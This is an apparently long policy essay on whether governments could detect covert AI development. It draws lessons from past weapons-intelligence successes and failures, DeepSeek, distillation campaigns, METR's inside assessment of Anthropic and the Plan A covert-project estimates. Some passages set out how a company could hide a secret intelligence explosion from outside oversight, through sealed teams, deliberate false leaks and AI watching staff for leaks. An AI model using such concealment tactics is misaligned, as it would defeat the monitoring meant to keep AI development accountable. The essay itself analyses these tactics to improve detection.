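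Some of the evidence was bad. The agencies decided that aluminium tubes were for centrifuges when Iraq wanted them for rockets, and they believed an Iraqi informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who had invented a fleet of mobile germ laboratories. The larger problem was that analysts remembered how much Iraq had hidden before 1991. When inspectors went back in late 2002 and found very little, many analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding things well, a belief that no inspection could have disproved. A government that had once missed a secret AI project might be just as hard to reassure.

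### Aum Shinrikyo and the pieces nobody put together

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious sect with a few trained chemists and biologists. In 1990 its members drove around Tokyo and other places spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, but it had no effect and nobody noticed. In 1993 they sprayed a liquid containing anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials collected a sample. Scientists who tested it years later found a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

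The sect had more success with sarin, a nerve gas. It bought the ingredients through its own companies and built a plant near Mount Fuji. In June 1994 its members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police suspected a local man because he kept chemicals at home, although he had reported the poisoning and his wife was among the victims. Villagers near the plant had complained of fumes, and the police found a residue of sarin production in the soil there. After a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995, the sect destroyed most of its stock and disguised the plant as a place of worship.

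Aum learned that the police were preparing a large raid and released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March, two days before the raid took place. Thirteen people died and thousands needed treatment. US Senate investigators reported later that year that Western intelligence agencies had not noticed the sect before the attack, even though it had bought equipment in several countries and tested nerve gas on sheep in Australia.

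Little of this was well hidden. Several Japanese police forces each had part of the evidence, including one investigating the disappearance of a lawyer who had opposed the sect. Japanese law also made the authorities reluctant to investigate a registered religion. A national agency that had compared the complaints, chemical purchases and missing-person reports could probably have worked out what was happening by late 1994.

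A small AI group would be harder to find in this way, because its work gives off no fumes that neighbours could smell or fall ill from. Aum's failures with biological weapons are somewhat reassuring, since they show that money and a few graduates may not be enough to build such weapons. But the sect had to make everything itself, while an AI group could start by downloading a capable model that someone else had built.

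### How often the estimates were right

A few researchers have looked beyond famous cases and scored large numbers of intelligence assessments. Alexander Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, reports that British and American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that about 80 per cent of those it could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early mistakes.

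These figures include correct "no" answers, so they do not show that agencies found 80 or 90 per cent of secret programmes. Most countries are not building a bomb in any given year. If five countries out of 100 have a secret programme, an analyst who always answers "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time and will find none of the five programmes.

The studies also differ on whether agencies more often overestimate or underestimate weapons programmes. Bollfrass found that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), which covered 16 of the 25 countries that had sought nuclear weapons, found overestimates far more common. The studies may be measuring different things, since an agency can wrongly expect many countries to want a bomb and still underestimate how fast the few serious ones are moving. WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed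 to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides* describes the second kind of error, reporting that American agencies had foreseen the general course of North Korea's programme for decades but not its rapid progress in 2017.

Bollfrass looked more closely at India and Argentina in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*. American, British and West German agencies usually described a country's existing equipment correctly but had much more trouble judging its intentions. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of most kinds of Indian test, though it admitted that India could hide preparations for a simple demonstration. Ministers received no warning before India set off its first device in May 1974. An American review found that analysts had paid little attention to the few useful reports, and that each group of collectors had assumed "the other guy" was mainly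 responsible for getting evidence of India's plans. Afterwards the agencies overestimated how eager India was for an arsenal, much as they later did with Iraq.

His other findings are mixed for AI monitoring. Agencies judged large and complex programmes less accurately than small ones, so a large project may be hard to understand even if it is easy to find. Surprisingly, they also did worse on programmes that relied on imports, although purchases abroad ought to leave records. They did better where international inspectors were present, even if the inspectors were only checking declared sites. West Germany had weak intelligence services, but it sold nuclear equipment to Argentina and learned a good deal through its close ties with the industry there. American companies that sell chips or cloud computing abroad may be able to learn about AI projects in the same way.

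None of these studies measures how long agencies took to find hidden programmes. In the six cases in the table where the main activity stayed hidden for at least a year after 1970, the median time to find it was between five and six years, but that is a small sample of famous cases.

### The programmes that nobody found

A more basic flaw is that the table can include only programmes that somebody eventually exposed. If a state ran a secret programme, gave it up and destroyed the records, nobody would know to add it. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 nuclear plants and marks those that may have been built in secret, but even this careful list has to leave out any that are still secret.

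Argentina came close to keeping its uranium enrichment plant in Patagonia secret. American assessments did not mention the plant until Argentina announced it in 1983. The CIA later said it had known about the site since 1981. But a former Argentine official, quoted by Bollfrass, said that the nuclear attaché at the American embassy asked to visit after seeing satellite images, and that the Argentines gave him a false tour with everything camouflaged.

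The known cases may also understate agencies' success. Agencies may have stopped some programmes and kept it secret, and fear of discovery has presumably kept some governments from starting one.

One way to reduce the bias is to look at countries that outsiders later searched thoroughly, or that opened up for their own reasons. In Germany in 1945, Allied teams found roughly what the better-informed analysts had expected. Libya's equipment in 2003 matched the estimates fairly well, and South Africa's announcement in 1993 that it had built six bombs confirmed old suspicions. But Iraq's programme in 1991 and the Soviet biological programme turned out to be much larger than anyone had thought, and in 2003 Iraq had no programme at all. So in six cases the agencies were about right three times, badly underestimated twice and raised one false alarm. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate,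 and suspicion partly prompted some of the searches, but this is a fairer test than the table.

Statisticians have another way to estimate the total number of programmes, including those not yet found, which they also use to count wild animals. If two agencies search independently, and one finds ten programmes, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists, there are probably about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 programmes, of which the agencies have found 14. Real agencies share tips and look in the same places, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Governments monitoring AI could reduce this error by having two teams search without sharing information.

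### Whether AI projects resemble weapons programmes

Secret nuclear weapons programmes are easier to detect than secret AI development, although experts and officials often compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and making these leaves physical evidence that hardly anything else produces. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that about 50 air samples a day, taken at random places, could monitor a country the size of China for secret plutonium extraction with 90 per cent certainty. Training an AI model gives off heat, but so do many other industrial activities. A developer can also test a new model in a locked room, with no explosion to detect, so its rivals may never get proof as solid as the radioactive dust collected in September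 1949 after the first Soviet nuclear test.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because large projects need many of them and few factories can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. That would limit the largest hidden cluster to roughly a million chips, which is still enough for ten clusters of 100,000. The paper describes a site with the power of 100,000 H100s as difficult to conceal, but does not rule one out.

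Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes. AI research that needs only a few chips is more like biological weapons research than nuclear weapons research. A small laboratory can do biological weapons research using equipment that has ordinary uses, and anyone with a sample of a pathogen can grow more. Agencies were much worse at finding biological programmes than nuclear ones, which is a reason to be pessimistic about finding small AI groups even if the nuclear record is fairly good.

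Most AI work is also commercial and legal, whereas a secret enrichment plant usually breaks a promise and is suspicious as soon as somebody finds it. Allison and Herzog, borrowing from the political scientist Vipin Narang, say a state can approach a bomb in three ways. It can hide the work, sprint for the weapon in the open, or hedge by building up the skills and equipment under cover of a lawful civilian industry and putting off the final decision. A state that wants superintelligence has little reason to hide at present, because it can hedge through its companies. A treaty that banned the work would make hiding more attractive, but its inspectors would probably improve the agencies' estimates, as inspectors did with nuclear programmes.

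### Does new technology help the hider or the searcher?

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of this contest for nuclear weapons. It gives one score, P, to the technology that helps a state build a bomb unseen, and another, D, to the technology for detecting it. What matters is the gap between them, P − D. The chance that the world detects a secret attempt is

0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

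so there is always at least a 10 per cent chance. P starts at 20 and D at 50, which makes detection nearly certain today. But the curve is steep. When the searchers are 10 points ahead, they detect 98 per cent of attempts, and when they are 10 points behind, they detect 12 per cent.

AI and other new tools then raise P smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. Detection improves only in jumps, as it has after past crises. The model includes two modest upgrades in a decade, or three larger and earlier ones under a crash programme. In some versions, more states attempt a secret bomb once they see that hiding has become easy. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

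| Initial doubling time of P | Modest upgrades | Crash programme | Modest upgrades, more states tempted | Crash programme, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection nearly removes the risk if the technology for hiding improves slowly, but does little if that technology improves very fast. In the fastest case, P overtakes D after about 13 months, and the crash programme delays this by only four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when P is rising steeply, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade.

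Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thought, not a forecast, and its assumptions determine much of the result. Detection never rises above 82 points, even with the crash programme, while concealment can reach 120, so rapid progress is bound to favour the hider. The model also assumes one secret attempt every 20 years. They defend this rate partly by counting the programmes discovered since 1991, but if an equal number went undiscovered, the true rate would be about twice as high. One of their checks also looks mistaken. They say that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but their formula gives a fall of only about 6 per cent.

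A version for AI projects would need different scores. Better algorithms and more efficient chips would raise P by shrinking the cluster that a state has to hide. The detection scores would need more thought, because software that can read every customs record and satellite photograph may improve as quickly as the AI it is used to find. Allison and Herzog mention such tools, but in their model the searchers get them only in occasional upgrades.

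## Telling how advanced a project is

After an agency finds an AI project, it still has to judge what the project's models can do. Its evidence may include a released model, published papers, an estimate of the project's chips, remarks from staff and perhaps a stolen document, any of which can be misleading.

Outsiders can directly test only released models, and a developer may have a better one in private. Papers explain methods, but not the ones a company most wants to keep secret. The number of chips a project has limits what it can train, although Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, calls chip totals unreliable proxies for progress.

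Staff can be honest and still give the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day must still wait for the training run. A spy who heard only the staff's figure would badly overestimate the company's progress.

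A stolen document might not show how advanced a project is either. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, it gave a central estimate of just under double but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, so a thief would have learned mainly that the company was unsure.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

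On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek said that R1 compared well with leading Western models and had cost far less to develop. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment" (FDD, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’*, 2025). Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that a week after the release, Nvidia lost 18 per cent of its market value, or $589 billion, in a day. The shares rose by about 9 per cent the next day.

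Much about DeepSeek was already public. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* points out that Chinese media had been publishing detailed profiles of the company since 2023, covering its pursuit of AGI and even the size of a new office. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024. In December DeepSeek released V3, the model it built R1 on, with a paper describing its design and training cost.

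Even so, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. Institutional Investor calls DeepSeek an "open secret to many" that still caught the American industry and its analysts off guard.

This looks more like a failure to pay attention than a failure to collect intelligence. What the agencies knew is classified, so they may have given a warning that nobody acted on. But they could have learned without a spy that DeepSeek existed, had chips and was making progress. The Cipher Brief article attributes the failure to priorities that still favoured traditional security threats, and to rules that make it hard for intelligence analysts to consult American companies. Fist (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* that the government lacked people able to analyse foreign models, so its first reaction relied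 on DeepSeek's own account of what R1 could do.

Some of this criticism depends on hindsight. Plenty of Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders and new offices in 2023, and an analyst who read those profiles had no strong reason to pick out DeepSeek. The V3 paper was a much better clue, and anyone who had trained a large model could have seen that it was important. But a warning based on it could have come only a few weeks before R1.

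#### What R1 really cost

The $5.6 million cost that DeepSeek reported for V3 alarmed investors. The company calculated it by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure leaves out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research. DeepSeek's parent company already owned about 10,000 Nvidia chips.

Outsiders can check whether the chip-hours are believable. V3 uses 37 billion weights to process each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. DeepSeek's chips could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in the reported chip-hours at top speed, so they would have needed to run at about a third of that speed, which is quite ordinary. The claim is therefore plausible, provided that DeepSeek reported the number of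 tokens correctly.

Fist judged V3 roughly equal to an American model that had finished training eight months earlier, and thought V3 had cost about a tenth as much. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to tenfold a year, the eight-month gap would explain a two- to fivefold saving. The remaining factor of two to five could come from good engineering, help from American models, or errors in the comparison.

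Turning V3 into R1 was even cheaper. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the extra training cost $294,000. The model tried mathematics and programming problems, software checked its answers, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever had led to correct ones. The method worked, and other developers soon used versions of it.

R1 was a real achievement, but not the leap ahead that the comparison with Sputnik implied. Washington first paid DeepSeek too little attention and then overestimated it, much as agencies did with India after its first nuclear test. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can provoke an attack even when those beliefs are wrong.

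### What tests of a released model can show

If a developer publishes a model's weights, an agency can run the model on its own computers as often as it likes. It can count the weights, study the design, and train the model further to see what other abilities emerge. If the developer only sells access to the model, the agency can still ask it questions and score the answers, but the developer may notice.

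Such tests show fairly well how far behind a developer's public models are. Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek itself put its V4 model three to six months behind. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found them behind American ones in performance, security and even cost.

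A test score is still easy to misread, because the developer may have tuned the model for the test or the testers may not have found the best way to use it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual restrictions and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. Even so, METR's measurement depended heavily on how it chose to treat the results. A foreign agency with an ordinary paid account would have much less access.

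### What records of copying revealed

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) makes it harder to judge a developer's abilities from the models it releases. The practice is often legitimate, and Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from its own larger ones. But a company that distils a rival's model can gain some of that model's abilities without being able to develop them itself. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo warning that this lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

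The company whose model the developer is copying may have good evidence, because it can record the questions the developer asks. Fox News reported that Anthropic alleged DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek said it used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training. Sixteen million exchanges, even split among three companies, are therefore enough to matter for post-training, though they contain far less text than is used in pretraining.

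In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies had sent their questions through cloud services, resellers and a grey market of "transfer stations" that hid who was asking.

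The warning shows how much an agency can learn about foreign laboratories from companies at home. It lists the models each developer copied and the skills each developer wanted, such as legal work, mathematics and programming. A developer that pays for a rival's answers in some field presumably cannot yet do as well in that field. MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyse its software. Records of that work could reveal more about the company's progress than its released models do.

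The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. They may be right, but their evidence about R1 is weak. The warning lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight came out after January 2025, too late to help train the original R1. They could have helped with later versions. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period when the agencies say the copying took place.

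The Cipher Brief reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating DeepSeek. DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1, but it accepts that V3's web data contained text written by other AI models. It is still unknown how much of R1's ability came from American models.

A covert project that worked from copies of open models behind an air gap would leave no such records. Any models it released would also reveal little about what it was hiding.

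### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use new models internally before selling them, and never sell some of them. METR's work at Anthropic covered benchmark scores for unreleased models. One of the most useful facts it obtained was the date each model became available to most employees. An agency that dates progress by product launches will be late by at least the time between that date and the launch.

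For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, provided access to their most capable internal models at the time.

A delay in releasing a model hides more progress when the field is moving faster. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a model it keeps private for three months may be as far ahead of its public models as one kept private for six months would have been before. Delays can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose Chinese developers release their models at once, while American developers wait three months. If the American lead looked like seven months based on public models, it would really be ten.

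#### Whether rapid progress could stay secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a more extreme case, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly without outsiders noticing. The essay calls this somewhat unlikely but plausible. A company might want secrecy to avoid pushing rivals to race harder, to prevent theft of the system, or to keep the government from shutting the project down or taking it over.

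There are good reasons to doubt that a company could hide how advanced its project is. It would need enormous data centres and a lot of money, and hundreds of employees might know. Foreign agencies would be looking, and the company might need customers to use a model in order to keep improving it. But according to the essay, a small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the company can erase. The company could also use AI to watch its remaining staff for leaks.

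Satellites would not help much, because the company would have built most of the data centres beforehand. The company could keep selling weaker models to pay its bills. The essay's middle estimate of the cost is between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the largest developers can already raise.

The public might not believe an employee who tried to warn them, because they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI. One reader pointed out that a company could make this worse by arranging false leaks. Another thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model doing research by itself. Another objection in the comments is that companies have not profited from secrecy so far, because they compete by selling their best models. If only one or two companies were capable of such progress, governments would know which ones to watch.

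Events in 2026 give each side some support. The public learned from METR that Anthropic had sped up, but the speed-up had begun about a year earlier, and most of the best evidence for it is still private. Complete secrecy seems hard for a company with thousands of staff and millions of customers, but hiding its pace for several months seems much easier.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

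METR's access at Anthropic gives an example of good evidence about progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Researchers could explain what the numbers meant. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

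The result was still very uncertain. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. One measure, based on a combined score from many tests, gave 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the share.

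In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If METR could not be sure even with inside access, a foreign government trying to police a red line with satellites and intercepts has little chance of doing better.

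Readers cannot check much of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative to remove details that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. Anthropic said outside evaluators were necessary partly because it could not publish sensitive information about its compute and training.

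OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company from November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the scheme does not provide it. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. The project is useful for safety but is not designed to measure how fast the company is progressing.

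No foreign agency has access like METR's, because Anthropic chose to open its records to METR and let its researchers talk. An agency that hacks the same records gets numbers without anyone to explain them, and a recruited employee can ask only a few odd questions before colleagues become suspicious. The agency must also consider whether the material is meant to deceive it. A company that knowingly gave a rival state this access would reveal its methods, and its own government would probably stop it.

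Foreign agencies can read the conclusions METR publishes, but the redactions hide the evidence from them as well as from competitors. Agencies may also want to recruit evaluators with inside knowledge, so companies will need to protect evaluators as carefully as their own staff.

### Signs of a bid for superintelligence

An agency cannot tell an ordinary business from a bid for superintelligence by the company's stated aims or buildings alone. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. Anyone trying to hide a project would ignore these standards, so an agency would still need other signs.

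| Sign | Ordinary explanation | What would make it more worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Many chips do work that no customer pays for | Training and routine experiments | Their share keeps growing while the products stay the same |
| The company does not sell its best model | Safety tests or a shortage of chips | Staff use it for research for many months |
| Models improve quickly without new researchers | Distillation from rivals | The models overtake every rival |
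| Distillation from rivals stops | Rivals have improved their defences | The company no longer has anything to learn from them |
| Secrecy suddenly increases | Fear of theft | Managers split researchers into sealed teams and stop them travelling |
| Spending far exceeds sales | Optimistic investors | A government pays and hides the purpose |

How a company uses its chips is probably the best of these signs, because a company that wants AI to do its research has to give the AI computing power. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests comparing a developer's total capacity with what its public products need. Suppose a company has a million H100e, and its sales imply that customers use between 300,000 and 500,000. At least half its capacity is then used for something else. That could be normal for a company training its next model. If the share rose to four-fifths while the company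 released nothing better, that would be much harder to explain commercially.

This method is weak because outsiders don't know how much computing power each answer takes. A company with a very efficient public model could free many chips for research without any visible change. Agencies could narrow the estimate by getting data from cloud providers or measuring how fast the models respond. They would learn far more from an insider who knew what the research chips were used for and how much of the work AI did unaided.

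Even several signs together would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that one large laboratory in 50 is making a secret bid, and that an agency sees three signs at one laboratory, each three times as common in laboratories making a bid as in others. If the signs are independent, the chance that the laboratory is making a bid rises from 2 per cent to about 36 per cent. The real chance would be lower, because fear of theft alone could explain the secrecy, the sealed teams and the unsold model. Such odds would justify a closer look or a demand for inspection, but would be a poor basis for sabotage.

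## Whether discovery would come in time

Finding a secret project helps only if somebody still has time to stop it. Western agencies learned the true size of the Soviet biological programme 17 years after it began and could still respond, because the Soviet Union had not used the weapons. If a secret project built superintelligence, its owner's rivals might not have that chance. How much warning they would get depends largely on whether the project has as many chips as the leading developers or only a small hidden stock.

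### The hidden project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy recommendation written as a story. In the story, companies would build superintelligence in about 2030 if nobody intervened. The United States and China instead agree to keep AI chips in data centres that each side can audit, and they let AI improve under a shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that outperforms the top human experts, use it for safety research, and allow superintelligence in 2040. A hidden project could ruin the plan by building superintelligence first.

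The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the United States act competently. It estimates that China could then divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives the median as roughly 0.5 per cent and says an American covert project could probably divert a similar share.

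Several other figures are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million H100e | World stock at the start of 2029 in the story | 100% |
| 98.5% of chips located | What inspectors find if China cheats as much as it can | 1.5% missing |
| 1.5 million H100e | Median amount diverted, before allowing for detection | 0.5% of about 300 million |
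| 500,000 H100e | The hidden Chinese project in one branch of the story | 0.25% of 200 million |

If 1.5 million is half a per cent of the total, the total is about 300 million, which is plausible for a deal that begins after the start of 2029. The share held by the project in the story is below the median but well within the range.

The 98.5 per cent comes from *Introducing Plan A* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan. That figure leaves 1.5 per cent missing, close to the top of the supplement's range. Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit, which doesn't follow. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, hiding 1.4 per cent of the world total would mean hiding 14 per cent of its own. An interview summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says that about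 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The remaining 1 per cent is in smaller sites, which are not necessarily secret.

A median of 0.5 per cent looks optimistic beside the record of export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Many of those chips are probably in ordinary businesses that would declare them under a treaty, but keeping the share to 0.5 per cent would still require much better controls. MIRI is more hopeful about its own proposed halt, and one of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring.

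### Why the hidden project needs more than a decade

Alexander reports that a hidden project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to set off rapid self-improvement. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated from the Chinese branch that the hidden project would match top experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. The pause begins when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, so the reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do that last year of work.

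The team answered that computing power drives progress and the project has very little of it. About half of the world's 200 million H100e were going into AI research and development, 200 times the project's 500,000. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to match a year of the world's work. If the speed of research rose with the square root of computing power, it would need about 14 years, roughly the square root of 200. The team's model is more complicated, but this rule shows roughly how much the number of chips matters. With 1.5 million H100e, the project would need about eight years.

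The project would also benefit from other people's research. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates the size of this benefit under three policies. It assumes that half of all progress comes from better methods and data, and half from computing power spent on training. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the half that comes from computing power.

| Policy | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress a hidden project could use | Safety-relevant information the public gets |
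|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all training code | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Let selected experts study the code behind an air gap and publish edited reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Seal off the code and the experts almost completely | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The essay labels the figures for methods and data as the share protected, but its totals are correct only if those figures are the share that leaks. Plan A follows the first policy. It allows more leakage so that outsiders can check each other's safety work, and it aims for progress to come from more chips, which are harder to steal than ideas.

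The project would also slow as its chips wore out, because it could not easily replace them. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 500,000 would shrink to about 114,000 in 14 years. MIRI also expects wear to reduce the unmonitored stock but knows of no good estimate of how long chips last.

#### Objections to the long delay

Some readers think the delay is far too long. One compared it with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which the leading company uses 4 × 10²⁸ operations to produce a superintelligent system. At 40 per cent of top speed, 500,000 H100s would take a little over six years to perform that many operations, and 1.5 million would take two. A hidden project would take longer unless it already knew how to build the system, because it would also need chips for experiments.

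Another reader shares Steven Byrnes's worry that open publication would help somebody find a learning method that needs only modest hardware. The AI Futures Project thinks such sudden jumps are rare, and points out that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair forecast for the next few years, but a weaker one over the 14 years the hidden project is supposed to need.

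A hidden project might also get help from the powerful AI that the deal makes legal. The team thinks monitoring would make this very hard to hide. A critic replied that, by the plan's own account, a cheat could hide research inside innocent-looking requests. The critic wanted numbers for this risk like those the plan gives for chips, where the aim is 99.99 per cent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 per cent of computing power. Even that standard would leave a large amount unverified as the stock grows. Plan A would eventually allow 100 billion H100e for monitored use, and 0.1 per cent of that is 100 million, 200 times the size of the hidden project in the story.

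### What odds the plan's authors give

A member of the team, replying to a reader's comment on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, put the chance that a hidden project would match top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a 20 per cent chance of a different outcome, in which a hidden project overtakes the deal or is so clearly about to that it forces the other governments to act. That could happen even after the project is discovered. Both sources give a higher probability, about 50 per cent, that the deal itself collapses or seriously weakens in its first ten years.

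Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they are still substantially uncertain. They think hidden projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when AI was already doing much of AI research.

In the story, governments are very confident by 2040 that no hidden project remains, partly because AI has given them tools that do not exist yet, including reliable lie detectors and ways to check how others use AI without exposing private data. One author puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds in this scenario, and says they are not essential to the case for the plan. The team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e even without the new tools, but is less sure.

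The overall risk also depends on whether anybody tries to cheat. One reader doubted that either government would, since both would be afraid of AI. The same reader put the chance that spies would uncover an attempt at over 70 per cent. Another replied that each side could still gain power by cheating, however low the two governments set the limit. If secret nuclear attempts occur on average once every 20 years, as Allison and Herzog assume, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40 per cent.

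### How long a project could stay hidden

Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret project, however long the project has already stayed hidden. The chance that the project is still hidden after n years is 0.7ⁿ. A project that needs three years would therefore have a 34 per cent chance of finishing undiscovered, and one that needs ten years would have a 3 per cent chance.

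The historical record is less encouraging. The hidden weapons programmes described earlier went undiscovered for a median of five to six years, which corresponds to about a 12 per cent chance of discovery each year. At that rate, a project has a 68 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years and a 28 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten. The next table combines both rates with the square-root rule and assumes that the chips last.

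| Hidden H100e | Years needed | Chance of staying hidden at 30% a year | Chance at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 22 | Under 0.1% | 6% |
| 500,000 | 14 | 0.7% | 16% |
| 1.5 million | 8 | 5% | 35% |
| 2.8 million | 6 | 12% | 47% |

A project with more chips would leave more traces, so its yearly risk of discovery should be higher, and the table leaves this out.

The yearly chances are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half of all hidden projects are careless, with a 59 per cent chance of discovery each year, and half are careful, with a 1 per cent chance. The average chance in the first year is still 30 per cent, but 52 per cent of the projects remain hidden after three years and 45 per cent after ten. If every project had an independent 30 per cent chance each year, only 3 per cent would remain hidden after ten years. Nearly all the projects still hidden by then are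 careful ones, and another decade of the same searching would find only about a tenth of them.

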